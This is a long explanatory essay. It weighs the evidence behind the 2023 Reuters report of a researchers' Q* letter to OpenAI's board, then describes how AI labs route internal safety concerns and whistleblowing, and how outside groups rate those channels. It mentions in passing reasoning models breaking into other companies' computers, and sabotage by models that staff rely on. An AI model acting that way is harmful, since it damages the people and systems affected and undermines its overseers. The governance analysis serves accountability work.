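OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 employees threatened to quit, and by late Tuesday he had his job back. On Wednesday evening Reuters published *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023), which reported that several researchers had written to the board before the firing about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. Two unnamed people told Reuters about the letter.

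One source said that the discovery, which OpenAI called Q* (pronounced "Q-Star"), was a model that could solve certain maths problems when given vast computing resources, though only at the level of schoolchildren. Researchers cared more about the kind of task than its level. Language models of that time could give a different answer each time to the same question, which is a more serious fault in arithmetic than in an essay. A model that reliably found the one right answer might be doing something closer to reasoning, and the source said the results had made researchers very optimistic.

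Reuters acknowledged that its reporters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do, and it did not specify which dangers the letter described. It also reported that the staff who wrote the letter had not answered requests for comment, which suggests that the reporters had names to contact, an easily missed point in the letter's favour.

Reuters also revised the story at least twice, apparently within about eleven hours. Copies that other outlets took at different times show the changes.

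| | First version | Second version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers did | "sent" the board a letter | "sent" the board a letter | "wrote" a letter to the board |
| Role of the letter and Q* | "a catalyst that caused the board to oust Altman" | "a key development ahead of the board's ouster" | "key developments before the board's ouster" |
| What Mira Murati told staff, according to one source | A letter about Q* "precipitated the board's actions" | A letter went to the board before the weekend's events | OpenAI acknowledged Q* and a letter, in a message that she sent |

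Murati was a senior executive who had briefly replaced Altman. In the first version of its story, Reuters cited her reported remark to explain the firing. In the second, it dropped that explanation and added OpenAI's reply that Murati had told employees what the media were about to report without commenting on its accuracy.

If OpenAI's account is right, the best confirmation in the story may have originated with reporters' own questions. Reporters would have asked the company about a letter, Murati would have warned staff that a story about a letter was coming, and someone who saw her message would have told Reuters that she had acknowledged one. Without the text of the message, outsiders can't tell whether she was confirming the letter or only describing the coverage.

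The change from "sent" to "wrote" matters too, because people write letters that they never deliver. The headline still said the researchers warned the board, which would require the letter to have been delivered. An earlier headline was apparently stronger, since the web address of one copy of the Reuters story still contains the words "precipitated by letter".

Every version kept the sources' description of the letter as one factor in a longer list of the board's grievances, which should have made readers cautious. A week later, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q\* That Led To Sam Altman's Ouster* (2023) said the board had reportedly fired Altman to stop him from releasing a "humanity-threatening AI model". Reuters had reported no planned release, and the IBTimes article was mainly about a denial that the letter had ever arrived.

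### The board's side

The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023) reported a denial the same night. A person familiar with the matter said that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough, and that research progress had played no part in the firing. The article also said that OpenAI's spokesperson had "refuted" the Reuters account, but she had only repeated that Murati didn't comment on its accuracy.

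About a week later, two people familiar with the board's thinking also denied that a letter had arrived and said it wasn't clear anyone had ever written one, according to The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023). These sources are anonymous, like Reuters's, and one of them may also be The Verge's source, so there may be only two people on each side.

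People close to the board should know better than other employees what the board received. They also had some reason to want the letter to be real. Critics were attacking the directors for firing a popular chief executive without a proper explanation, and a letter from frightened scientists would have given them one. A director might have chosen not to confirm the letter to avoid looking panicked or to protect a confidential project, but on balance I would expect a self-serving director to have confirmed it.

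An OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that the researchers' concerns had not precipitated the board's actions. That statement doesn't dispute that researchers had concerns. Two people familiar with Q* confirmed to the magazine that the project existed and that OpenAI had applied it to maths, but unlike some of their colleagues, they doubted that it was impressive enough to cause existential dread.

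The Information published its own Q* story on the same evening as Reuters. It reported that a demonstration had circulated inside OpenAI and that the pace of the work had alarmed some safety researchers. Reuters also reported the advance and the alarm, along with a letter that The Information didn't report, as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* (2023) pointed out.

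Several people then spoke under their own names. Emmett Shear, whom the board had made interim chief executive for a few days, said that it had not removed Altman over a specific safety issue, though he may only have been repeating what the directors told him. Murati said after Altman's return that the events had nothing to do with AI safety, according to BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q\* AI Breakthrough?* (2023). Altman himself called Q* an "unfortunate leak" and declined to discuss it. The Decoder took this as indirect confirmation of the project, which was reasonable because "leak" usually refers to real information.

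Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, gave her first long interview about it in May 2024. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that she disputed the idea that a technical advance had frightened the board. She said the board fired Altman because he had for years withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. She also said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Tensions peaked after she co-published a paper in October 2023 that praised Anthropic's approach to safety. By her account, Altman then lied to other directors to try to get her off the board. The directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about firing him by then, she said.

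Toner was defending her own decision, so her account of Altman's conduct calls for some caution. It has partial support from a law firm hired by the new board. Fortune (2024) reports that the firm found that trust had broken down between the old board and Altman, but concluded that nothing he had done required his removal.

### From Q* to o1

Outside researchers were mostly unimpressed by Q* in 2023. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute thought it was probably connected to work on high-school maths, and noted that OpenAI had already published a related technique that year. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, doubted that OpenAI's researchers had ideas that nobody else in the field had. He also saw no evidence that the company was on a path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks.

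Reuters' *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (July 2024) identified Strawberry as the new name for Q*. This time the reporters had seen an internal document, which set out a plan for models that could plan ahead, browse the internet by themselves and carry out what OpenAI called "deep research". Two sources also described demonstrations earlier that year in which a model that OpenAI staff called Q* answered science and maths questions that no commercial model could answer.

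One source compared Strawberry to the Self-Taught Reasoner, a Stanford method from 2022. A model writes out its reasoning as it attempts problems, the developers train it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and the process repeats. Maths suits this method because a program can check the answers. A similar method would explain why researchers got excited about a model that could only do school problems, since a method that works on easy problems may keep working as the problems get harder.

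The July report is weaker evidence about November 2023 than it first appears. Anna Tong worked on both Reuters stories, so the second was not an independent check on the first. The demonstrations took place in 2024, so they can't show what the model could do when Altman was fired. Reuters also did not make clear whether the link between Strawberry and Q* came from the document or only from a source.

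OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and press reports identified it as the Strawberry model. The company had trained it with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In 2023, GPT-4 had barely beaten random guessing on a set of science questions that people with a relevant PhD can mostly answer and others mostly can't. The new model got about 70 per cent of them right.

Assuming Q* did lead to o1, the researchers' optimism was largely justified. Lambert also seems to have been right about the kind of work involved. Many people who argued about whether Q* was a "breakthrough" overlooked that it could extend familiar ideas and still be important.

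The claim that Q* "could threaten humanity" is harder to judge. The public used o1 without any such disaster, but the researchers may have been warning about where the work would lead rather than about a model that did school maths. Reasoning models have since produced major proofs and broken into other companies' computers, so that concern no longer seems far-fetched. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the researchers meant this without seeing the letter.

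### What the witnesses said under oath

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. The case went to trial in 2026 and gave lawyers a chance to ask the people who fired Altman why they had done it.

Musk's *Complaint* (2024), an earlier filing in a California state court, alleged that Q* had "an even stronger claim to AGI" than GPT-4. This mattered because Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board decided whether a technology had reached it. A letter in which OpenAI's own scientists told the board of a momentous discovery would have been very useful to Musk's lawyers.

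Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director at the time of the firing, gave a deposition on 1 October 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* posted online does contain a secret document that reached directors before the firing, but it is a 52-page memo about Altman that Sutskever wrote himself. He sent it to the three independent directors, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, at their request. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another.

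Sutskever thought the board should fire Altman and had been considering it for at least a year. He had waited until several directors left and a majority of those remaining was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That explains the timing of the firing without any discovery.

The other witnesses gave similar reasons:

- Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns. She described a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, and no single decisive act, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field, in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (2026). Global News also reported her account of Sutskever's approach.
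- McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns", which covered resistance to oversight, lies and complaints from senior leaders, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.
- Murati said that Altman told different people opposite things and created chaos. But she had wanted him to stay, and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

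Murati's testimony fits badly with the first Reuters version. If she had known that a letter about Q* triggered the firing, she would already have had much of the justification she was asking for.

Safety played a part in the firing, but mainly as a question of honesty. Sutskever's memo raised a dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, needed review by an internal safety board. Futurism's *Trial by Fire* describes a book's account of what seems to be the same episode. In that account, Altman said a company lawyer had told him a product needed no safety review, and the lawyer denied it. Murati's remark that the events had nothing to do with AI safety was therefore too sweeping. But the dispute was over the review of a commercial product, which is far less serious than a discovery that threatens humanity.

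Neither Q* nor a researchers' letter comes up in the posted pages of the deposition or in these accounts of the testimony, but these sources cover only part of what the witnesses said. The posted transcript contains 27 of the deposition's at least 353 pages, or less than 8 per cent. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) records that Sutskever also appeared at the trial. For Toner, McCauley and Murati, the accounts consist of a few sentences that reporters picked from long video depositions. Witnesses also have little reason to bring up a letter if no lawyer asks about it.

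Much of Sutskever's memo came from Murati, and he had not checked her account with the other people it named. He admitted that he had thought he knew what happened over GPT-4 Turbo, but "I knew it through secondhand knowledge". If a director could make that mistake in a memo meant to get a colleague fired, an employee talking anonymously to a reporter could easily make it too.

### Grading the claims

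The Admiralty scale, as adapted for the Axios story, gives a C to well-placed insiders and an F to sources whose access is unclear. Some claims in the Reuters report have moved up this scale and others have moved down.

| Claim | Kind | November 2023 | Now | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q* solved school-level maths problems | Capability | C3 | C1 | Other newsrooms' sources confirmed the project and its use on maths |
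| Q* was an important advance | Capability | C3 | C2 | The 2024 demonstrations and o1 |
| Some researchers were worried about it | Alarm | F3 | C2 | Separate reporting by The Information and The Atlantic |
| A warning letter reached the board | Alarm | F3 | F4 | Denials and a mostly silent record |
| The letter helped to cause the firing | Consequence | F3 | F5 | The directors' own reasons, under oath |

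The alarm claim needs two rows because there is better evidence that safety researchers were worried than that they wrote a letter. Researchers can be alarmed by a demonstration without writing to anyone about it.

### Putting a number on the letter

"Doubtful" could mean 10 per cent or 40. Bayes' rule gives a way to be more exact, and it is easiest to use in odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

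In symbols, for a claim H and a piece of evidence E:

P(H | E) ÷ P(not H | E) = [P(H) ÷ P(not H)] × [P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not H)]

The last bracket is the likelihood ratio. Odds of *a* to *b* mean a probability of *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), so odds of 3 to 1 mean 75 per cent.

We can weigh the claim that a warning letter from researchers reached the board before the firing by imagining 2,000 situations like this one, with such a letter in half of them. For each new piece of evidence, we remove the situations in which it would not have appeared. The percentages below are invented.

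| Evidence | Appears if a letter arrived | Appears if none did | Likelihood ratio | Situations left, with and without a letter | Probability of a letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1,000 and 1,000 | 50% |
| The Reuters report | 60% | 20% | 3 | 600 and 200 | 75% |
| The denials | 30% | 90% | 1/3 | 180 and 180 | 50% |
| A silent sworn record | 20% | 80% | 1/4 | 36 and 144 | 20% |

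The report and the denials cancel exactly, because their ratios are 3 and 1/3. The rest of the change in the odds comes from the silence, whose ratio is the easiest to dispute. That ratio is based on the assumption that, if a letter had arrived, there would have been an 80 per cent chance of a mention in the public part of the record. So little of the record is public that silence might be 60 per cent likely even if there was a letter, against 90 per cent if there wasn't, which gives a ratio of only 2/3.

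| Starting odds | Report | Denials | Silence | Probability of a letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 20% |
| 1 to 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 40% |
| 1 to 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 43% |
| 1 to 1 | 5 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 65% |
| 1 to 4 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 6% |

The fourth row is for a reader who strongly trusts Reuters, perhaps because its reporters seem to have known who wrote the letter. The last row is for a reader who thinks such letters are rare and starts at 20 per cent. Neither is unreasonable, but their final estimates differ by more than a factor of ten.

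Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the claim is true, and here they may not be. Toner or McCauley could have been among the people who spoke to The Messenger. A director who had already denied the letter to a reporter was unlikely to describe it in court, so her silence there adds little, which is another reason to prefer the weaker ratio for silence. But the directors had a motive to confirm a letter, which makes their denials somewhat stronger evidence than ordinary ones. An estimate between 20 and 40 per cent seems fair, and a much narrower range would probably be too precise for this evidence.

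The claim that the letter caused the firing must be less probable still, or at best equally probable, because a letter that never arrived can't have caused anything:

P(arrived and caused) = P(arrived) × P(caused, if it arrived)

If there is a 20 per cent chance that the letter arrived, and a 25 per cent chance that it then made a difference, the chance that it helped to cause the firing is 5 per cent. If the chance that it arrived is 40 per cent, the result is 10 per cent. Even a reader who is certain that any such letter would have swayed the board can't put the chance that it helped to cause the firing above the chance that it arrived.

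But many people intuitively find a secret letter that explains why a board fired a famous chief executive more likely than a secret letter alone, because the explanation makes a satisfying story. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

### How a real advance came with a doubtful letter

One of the two people who told Reuters about the letter also described Q*, and turned out to be broadly right about it. This makes the source somewhat more credible, since it shows they had real access to OpenAI's research. But very few staff could have known what the directors had read, far fewer than could have seen a demonstration of Q* or heard about one from a colleague.

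The most likely explanation, though no witness has confirmed it, is that people inside OpenAI connected two separate facts. A new model had worried some of their colleagues, and the board had fired their chief executive and wouldn't properly say why. Sutskever was linked to both, because Q* built on his research and he was one of the directors who voted Altman out. The day before the firing, Altman told a summit in San Francisco that he had been in the room "in the last couple weeks" when OpenAI pushed back "the veil of ignorance". The final Reuters report, as TechCentral carried it, ended with that remark followed by "A day later, the board fired Altman."

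The memo may have contributed to the story. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, but somebody could still have heard that a senior scientist had written to the board about something serious. In retelling, "Ilya wrote to the board about Sam" could have become "researchers wrote to the board about Q*". However, Reuters described several authors and apparently tried to contact them, which weakens this theory. Alternatively, researchers might have written a real letter but never sent it, or sent it to someone other than the directors. In any of these cases, Reuters would have had honest sources and a real advance to report, but the board would never have seen the letter.

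## How a concern is raised inside a lab

In November 2023, no frontier lab had published a procedure for handling a warning like the supposed Q* letter. OpenAI started an anonymous reporting line in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026) and published its rules that October. Anthropic published its own in December 2025. These documents describe the companies' escalation channels, the fixed routes by which an employee's concern should reach someone with the power to act on it.

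Suppose an engineer at an AI lab learns that colleagues are using an internal model that failed a safety test, and a manager tells the engineer not to worry. What happens next depends on the company and, to a surprising degree, on how the engineer words the complaint.

### The route at Anthropic

Anthropic's published channel is for breaches of its safety framework, so the engineer first has to work out whether using the model is a breach. It may not be, because the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has no general rule that staff must stop using a model that fails a test. Most of the policy's firm commitments are procedural. For example, the company must publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and must either keep to the safeguards the report describes or disclose noteworthy departures.

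The complaint "We are ignoring a failed test" might therefore fall outside the channel. The engineer would have a stronger case with "The last Risk Report describes monitoring that this model doesn't have, and nobody is recording the change." Another possible breach is missing a deadline. Once Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose much greater risks from automated research or high-stakes misalignment than any model it has analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. High-stakes misalignment means sabotage by a model that staff rely on heavily.

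The lapses Anthropic itself has disclosed were of this procedural sort. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal.

An engineer who isn't sure about a concern can ask about it informally. Anthropic (2026) lists this option among the additions to its noncompliance policy, which it released to staff in February 2026 and posted publicly on 24 March. An informal conversation doesn't trigger an investigation. That makes the conversation easier to start, but it probably also means the board never hears about it.

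At Anthropic, a formal report can go by email or through an anonymous hotline. The hotline uses software from an outside firm, NAVEX, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a nonprofit that advises AI company insiders and campaigns for better reporting channels.

By default, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, investigates. In December 2025 this was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. The officer knows the rules well but also approves decisions about developing and deploying models, so in the engineer's case, the investigator could be the person who allowed colleagues to use the model.

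To guard against this, Anthropic lets staff choose another recipient, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Under the December 2025 version, such a complaint went to Anthropic's president, so one senior executive would have been judging another. The engineer should find out who approved the model's use. If it was the officer, the report should say so, because otherwise it may never reach a director.

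Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms and keep a record of its findings. It updates the board every quarter on all reports, substantiated or not. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly and "may" tell the public. Outsiders have no assurance of hearing about even the most serious confirmed breach.

Employees can also check what the company publishes. Anthropic gives at least 200 employees the full text of each final Risk Report, and all staff with regular clearance get a lightly redacted one. Both groups can compare their copy with the public version and object if the two give different impressions. They could reasonably have objected to the August report, because its public version was more definite than the private one about how little AI had sped up research.

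### The route at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, is much broader. It applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services to the company, and covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. An engineer doesn't need to identify a broken rule to raise a concern. But OpenAI handles reports of misconduct quite differently from safety concerns.

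| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Someone intentionally breaks a company policy on testing or using AI | A model is in use without enough protection against a known risk |
| Question for reviewers | Did anyone break a law or a policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
| Who handles it | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations or a security team | Compliance, with subject-matter experts |
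| Timing | Aims to acknowledge it within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days | No deadline; Compliance tells the employee when the review is over |
| Who else may hear of it | The board's Audit Committee | Senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |

OpenAI could treat the engineer's complaint as a safety concern or as a report of misconduct. It gives noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but it counts intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. An engineer who writes "I don't think this model is safe enough to use" will get a review that OpenAI says is "not considered a formal investigation". One who writes "The team knew the framework ruled this out and went ahead" is more likely to get an investigator who collects documents and interviews people. But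 an engineer who has seen only a test result may have no evidence of what the team knew.

A safety review can end with the finding that the appropriate people have already made the decision. This is partly reasonable, because safety researchers often disagree in good faith and a compliance officer is poorly placed to overrule them. But the engineer could learn that executives had considered the failed test, even though no one independent had judged whether they were right to continue. OpenAI prepares staff for this outcome by telling them in its policy that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong" if colleagues made the decision with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate.

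An engineer who is afraid to give their name can report a concern anonymously, in speech or writing, through OpenAI's Integrity Line. Compliance manages the line and can send questions back through it without learning who the person is. OpenAI says it can't see metadata that would identify them. The content of a report may still reveal who made it, especially if only a few people saw the test result it describes.

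OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who reports a concern in good faith, which requires a reasonable belief but not proof. The ban covers dismissal, demotion and subtler treatment, such as a pattern of isolating someone. It does not cover "honest feedback or performance management", so an employee who gets a poor review a month after complaining may have trouble showing that the two are connected. Staff may go to outside authorities without telling the company, but the policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct.

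OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) would have helped the engineer less. It was three pages long and set no deadlines. It covered AI safety only where someone had broken a law or company policy. Concerns about business or policy decisions, including research plans and product launches, went to the teams responsible for the subject. The engineer's complaint might well have gone to the people who had decided to keep using the model. Compliance now acts as an intermediary between the engineer and those people, and can escalate the complaint.

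The 2024 policy prohibited staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report. The main text of the 2026 policy has no such sentence, so this protection seems to be gone.

### Who can stop a model

A concern can stop a model only if it reaches someone with the power to stop it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the company can keep developing or deploying the models it covers. They then send their decision, the Risk Report and internal feedback on the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and appoint some of its directors.

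Both bodies normally hear about the decision after the executives have made it. Anthropic needs their explicit approval only when it relies heavily on a "marginal risk" argument, which holds that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already create. An extra check makes sense there, because a company in a race can nearly always make that argument by pointing to a competitor.

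In April 2026, the Trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject Anthropic's choice of reviewer. An outside review is required when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Because Anthropic said in November that it had met that threshold, under the July rules its next heavily redacted report should go to at least one reviewer with no financial interest in the company. The reviewer would see nearly everything, and Anthropic would ask for public comments within 30 days.

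At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises on whether safeguards are adequate, but senior leaders can override it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, recommends that OpenAI remove this power in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. The board's Safety and Security Committee is above the leadership, and Compliance can take a safety concern directly to it.

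OpenAI reportedly dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026, seven months after it published the reporting policy. The policy doesn't mention that team, so the engineer's official route for raising a concern is the same as before. But a committee depends on the people who run the tests and explain the results to it, and the January policy doesn't show who does that work now. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra in September, so someone there could still halt a release. However, the explanation came from Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, rather than from either committee, so it is unclear who made the final decision.

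The other companies' arrangements are even less clear. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without executives' agreement. Its reviewers found that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions, and that xAI's doesn't specify who makes them.

These bodies also pay more attention to releases than to the internal use that worries the engineer. OpenAI told the institute that outside safety tests of its most capable public model had finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company. At Anthropic, when staff start using a risky internal model between two Risk Reports, the next report has to discuss whether that decision still looks reasonable, but staff may have been using the model for months by then.

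### What other companies disclose

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy. Google's code of conduct lists ways to raise a concern and promises that nobody will suffer retaliation for using them. The company described its system in more detail in its answers to the institute's survey.

Meta publishes a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. Its code of conduct mentions a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, which outsiders can't access. The company told the institute that it was developing a separate procedure for AI risks that would let staff anonymously report breaches of its safety framework. All reports would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

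xAI has published no policy either. It has stated that its employees have whistleblower protections that let them tell government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". That would be little use to the engineer, whose concern may be serious without being imminent. xAI answered the institute's survey in 2025 but not in 2026.

The institute doesn't grade Microsoft, but it names the company, along with Volkswagen and Siemens, as a large firm that is open about its internal whistleblowing system. Some such firms publish annual statistics. This openness doesn't show how Microsoft would handle a complaint about an unreleased AI model. Investigating one may require quite different skills from investigating fraud.

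### How outsiders rate the channels

AIWI started a campaign in July 2025, with more than 35 signatories, to get the labs to publish their policies. AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out three levels of openness. A company at Level 0 discloses only that a policy exists, perhaps with a hotline number. Level 1 requires the full policy, including who investigates, how long they have and how to appeal. Level 2 requires evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports and what came of them.

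OpenAI and Anthropic are at Level 1, and no frontier lab has reached Level 2. The campaign's table still lists Anthropic as not having published its policy, although AIWI welcomed the policy in December 2025. The levels measure only openness, so a company could reach Level 2 by publishing figures that show its system works very badly.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's January policy the most comprehensive from any frontier lab. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the 2024 version and found that the new one at least partly addressed 8 of them, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so AIWI's campaign doesn't deserve all the credit for the changes.

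The remaining gaps would matter to the engineer. AIWI found no right of appeal, no way to go straight to the board's safety committee after an unsatisfactory answer, and no sign that the promise of protection is legally binding beyond what the law already requires. Only the European Union appendix requires OpenAI to get consent from the person who reported before sharing their identity more widely. The policy also does not explicitly commit to some things that California law requires, including monthly updates to that person and quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may do these things without having written them down, but an employee deciding whether to come forward can rely only on the written policy.

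The Future of Life Institute uses 29 criteria, taken mostly from international standards and the EU's whistleblowing directive. It scores each from 0 to 10 and gives 0 where it has no information. The number of criteria in each category is in brackets below.

| Category | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels, access and coverage (8) | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
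| Protection from retaliation (7) | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations (5) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI-specific provisions (4) | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Alibaba and Mistral score 0.5 overall, and DeepSeek and Z.ai score 0.

The differences between the top three are too small to mean much. The institute gives OpenAI 0 on whether investigators and anonymous reporters can write to each other, although OpenAI's policy describes a way to do so. Full marks would raise OpenAI's score to about 5.6. But the institute also gives OpenAI 10 for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, which AIWI couldn't find in the same policy. AIWI's reading seems closer to the text, which provides only for a check for conflicts of interest and possible notice to the Audit Committee. Correcting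 both scores would leave OpenAI's overall score unchanged. Google gets 10 on each of the four AI-specific criteria but 9 for the category as a whole.

Google's marks also rest largely on its own survey answers, which the institute can't verify. Google gets only 2 for making the policy easy to find. Someone choosing between job offers could check Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises, but would have to take most of Google's on trust.

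The lower rows of the table are more informative than the ranking. Two of them score whether a company commits to acknowledging a report within seven days and giving feedback within three months. Anthropic gets 0 for both, and OpenAI gets 10 for each. Only Google scores above 0 for an appeal process. The governance items cover measuring whether the system works, keeping secure records, training staff and commissioning outside audits. Every company gets 0 on all of these, except Meta on training. AIWI reached similar conclusions about OpenAI, but the institute researched these policies with AIWI's support, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

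A separate panel of experts graded each company's overall governance and accountability, including how it has treated people who speak up. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The panel thought several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had treated such people worse than their policies would suggest.

### How the channels fail

The simplest way a concern can fail is that the reporting policy doesn't cover it. Anthropic's published policy excludes misconduct unrelated to its safety framework and leaves it to other, unpublished policies. It could also exclude a real danger that the framework doesn't address. Version 3 of the framework may have made this more likely. Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other companies did. It replaced that promise with public goals that it explicitly does not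 treat as hard commitments, so employees can no longer report a breach of the promise.

A complaint that qualifies may go to someone with a reason to dismiss it. Anthropic's default investigator helps approve the decisions that staff are likely to complain about. Meta's planned procedure would send reports to the executive responsible for its AI. AIWI could not tell how independent OpenAI's Compliance team is of the legal department, human resources and senior executives. The institute scored the companies on having an impartial person or department receive reports, giving Google 8, Anthropic 5, and OpenAI, Meta and xAI 3 each.

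An independent investigator may be too far from the research to understand it. A compliance officer who has never trained a model, or a director with no technical background, will need an expert to explain the failed test, and at a company with a small safety team the best expert may be a friend or rival of someone involved. The assessors now embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI might help, since they have the knowledge and don't work for the company, but neither company's published reporting policy gives them a role in handling complaints.

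AIWI concluded from interviews with current and former insiders at several frontier labs that many employees don't know that the channel exists or how it works. One respondent to its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected using them to bring "subtle, indirect consequences". A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically found out when someone attended training on internal whistleblowing, which would discourage the people who most needed the training.

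AIWI doesn't say how many interviews it did or what share of people said these things, and those willing to talk to a whistleblowing group may be more distrustful than their colleagues. A lab could easily find out how many of its staff agree by surveying them anonymously, but no lab has published the results of such a survey.

A reporting channel also doesn't help if the people who see a problem don't regard it as one. OpenAI's on-call staff had no concern to report when they let the test continue after the June alert, so even an excellent hotline would have made no difference. Someone else would have had to see the alert and disagree, which is an argument for showing safety results to more people, as Anthropic does with its Risk Reports.

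### What published counts would show

None of the labs regularly publishes how many concerns its staff raise or what comes of them. By contrast, AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 per cent of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports. Anthropic is probably the closest of the labs to publishing such statistics. It gives its board quarterly updates, has committed to monitoring how staff follow the policy, and once gave METR some informal information about how much staff used the channel.

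The number of reports at a lab is easy to misread on its own. If two labs of the same size published figures for a year, one with 60 reports and the other with 2, the second might have fewer problems, or its staff might be afraid to report them. Evidence from other industries favours caution about low numbers. A 2020 George Washington University study, cited by AIWI, examined nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a lab shouldn't be embarrassed by a high count.

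Other figures would help separate the explanations. A falling share of anonymous reports would suggest that staff trust the system more. The share of reporters who leave within a year would be a rough check on retaliation. Outcomes matter most, particularly how many reports the company substantiated, how many reached the board and how many changed a decision about a model. The company decides what counts as substantiated, so an outside auditor would need to check a sample.

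Readers could judge a leak much better with such figures. The earlier example assumed that 5 per cent of all alarms inside the labs were serious, which gave a leaked alarm a 34 per cent chance of being serious. With the same leak rates, that chance rises to 53 per cent if the share is 10 per cent, and falls to about 9 per cent if it is 1 per cent. Readers currently have to guess the share, and a published count of substantiated reports would at least narrow the range, though not every substantiated breach is a serious danger.

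A lab's complaint counts could sometimes test a particular story too. If a newspaper reported that a dozen employees had filed formal complaints about a model in October, and the lab's figures showed three complaints for the whole quarter, the reader would have good reason to doubt the story, though the lab might have counted a letter with twelve signatures as one complaint, or the staff might have objected in meetings instead of using the formal channel. OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion first, and Anthropic's informal inquiries don't lead to an investigation, so the official figures would probably leave out most of the worry inside either company.

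## How a concern is taken outside the company

Suppose the engineer from the previous section has reported that colleagues are using an internal model that failed a safety test, and Compliance has replied that the right people made that decision. The engineer still thinks the decision was wrong. The table lists the main ways to take the concern outside the company, roughly in order of legal safety for someone who works in California.

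| Route | Legal position | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator, such as the state Attorney General | The law forbids retaliation if the report qualifies | Almost nothing, apart from yearly totals from 2027 |
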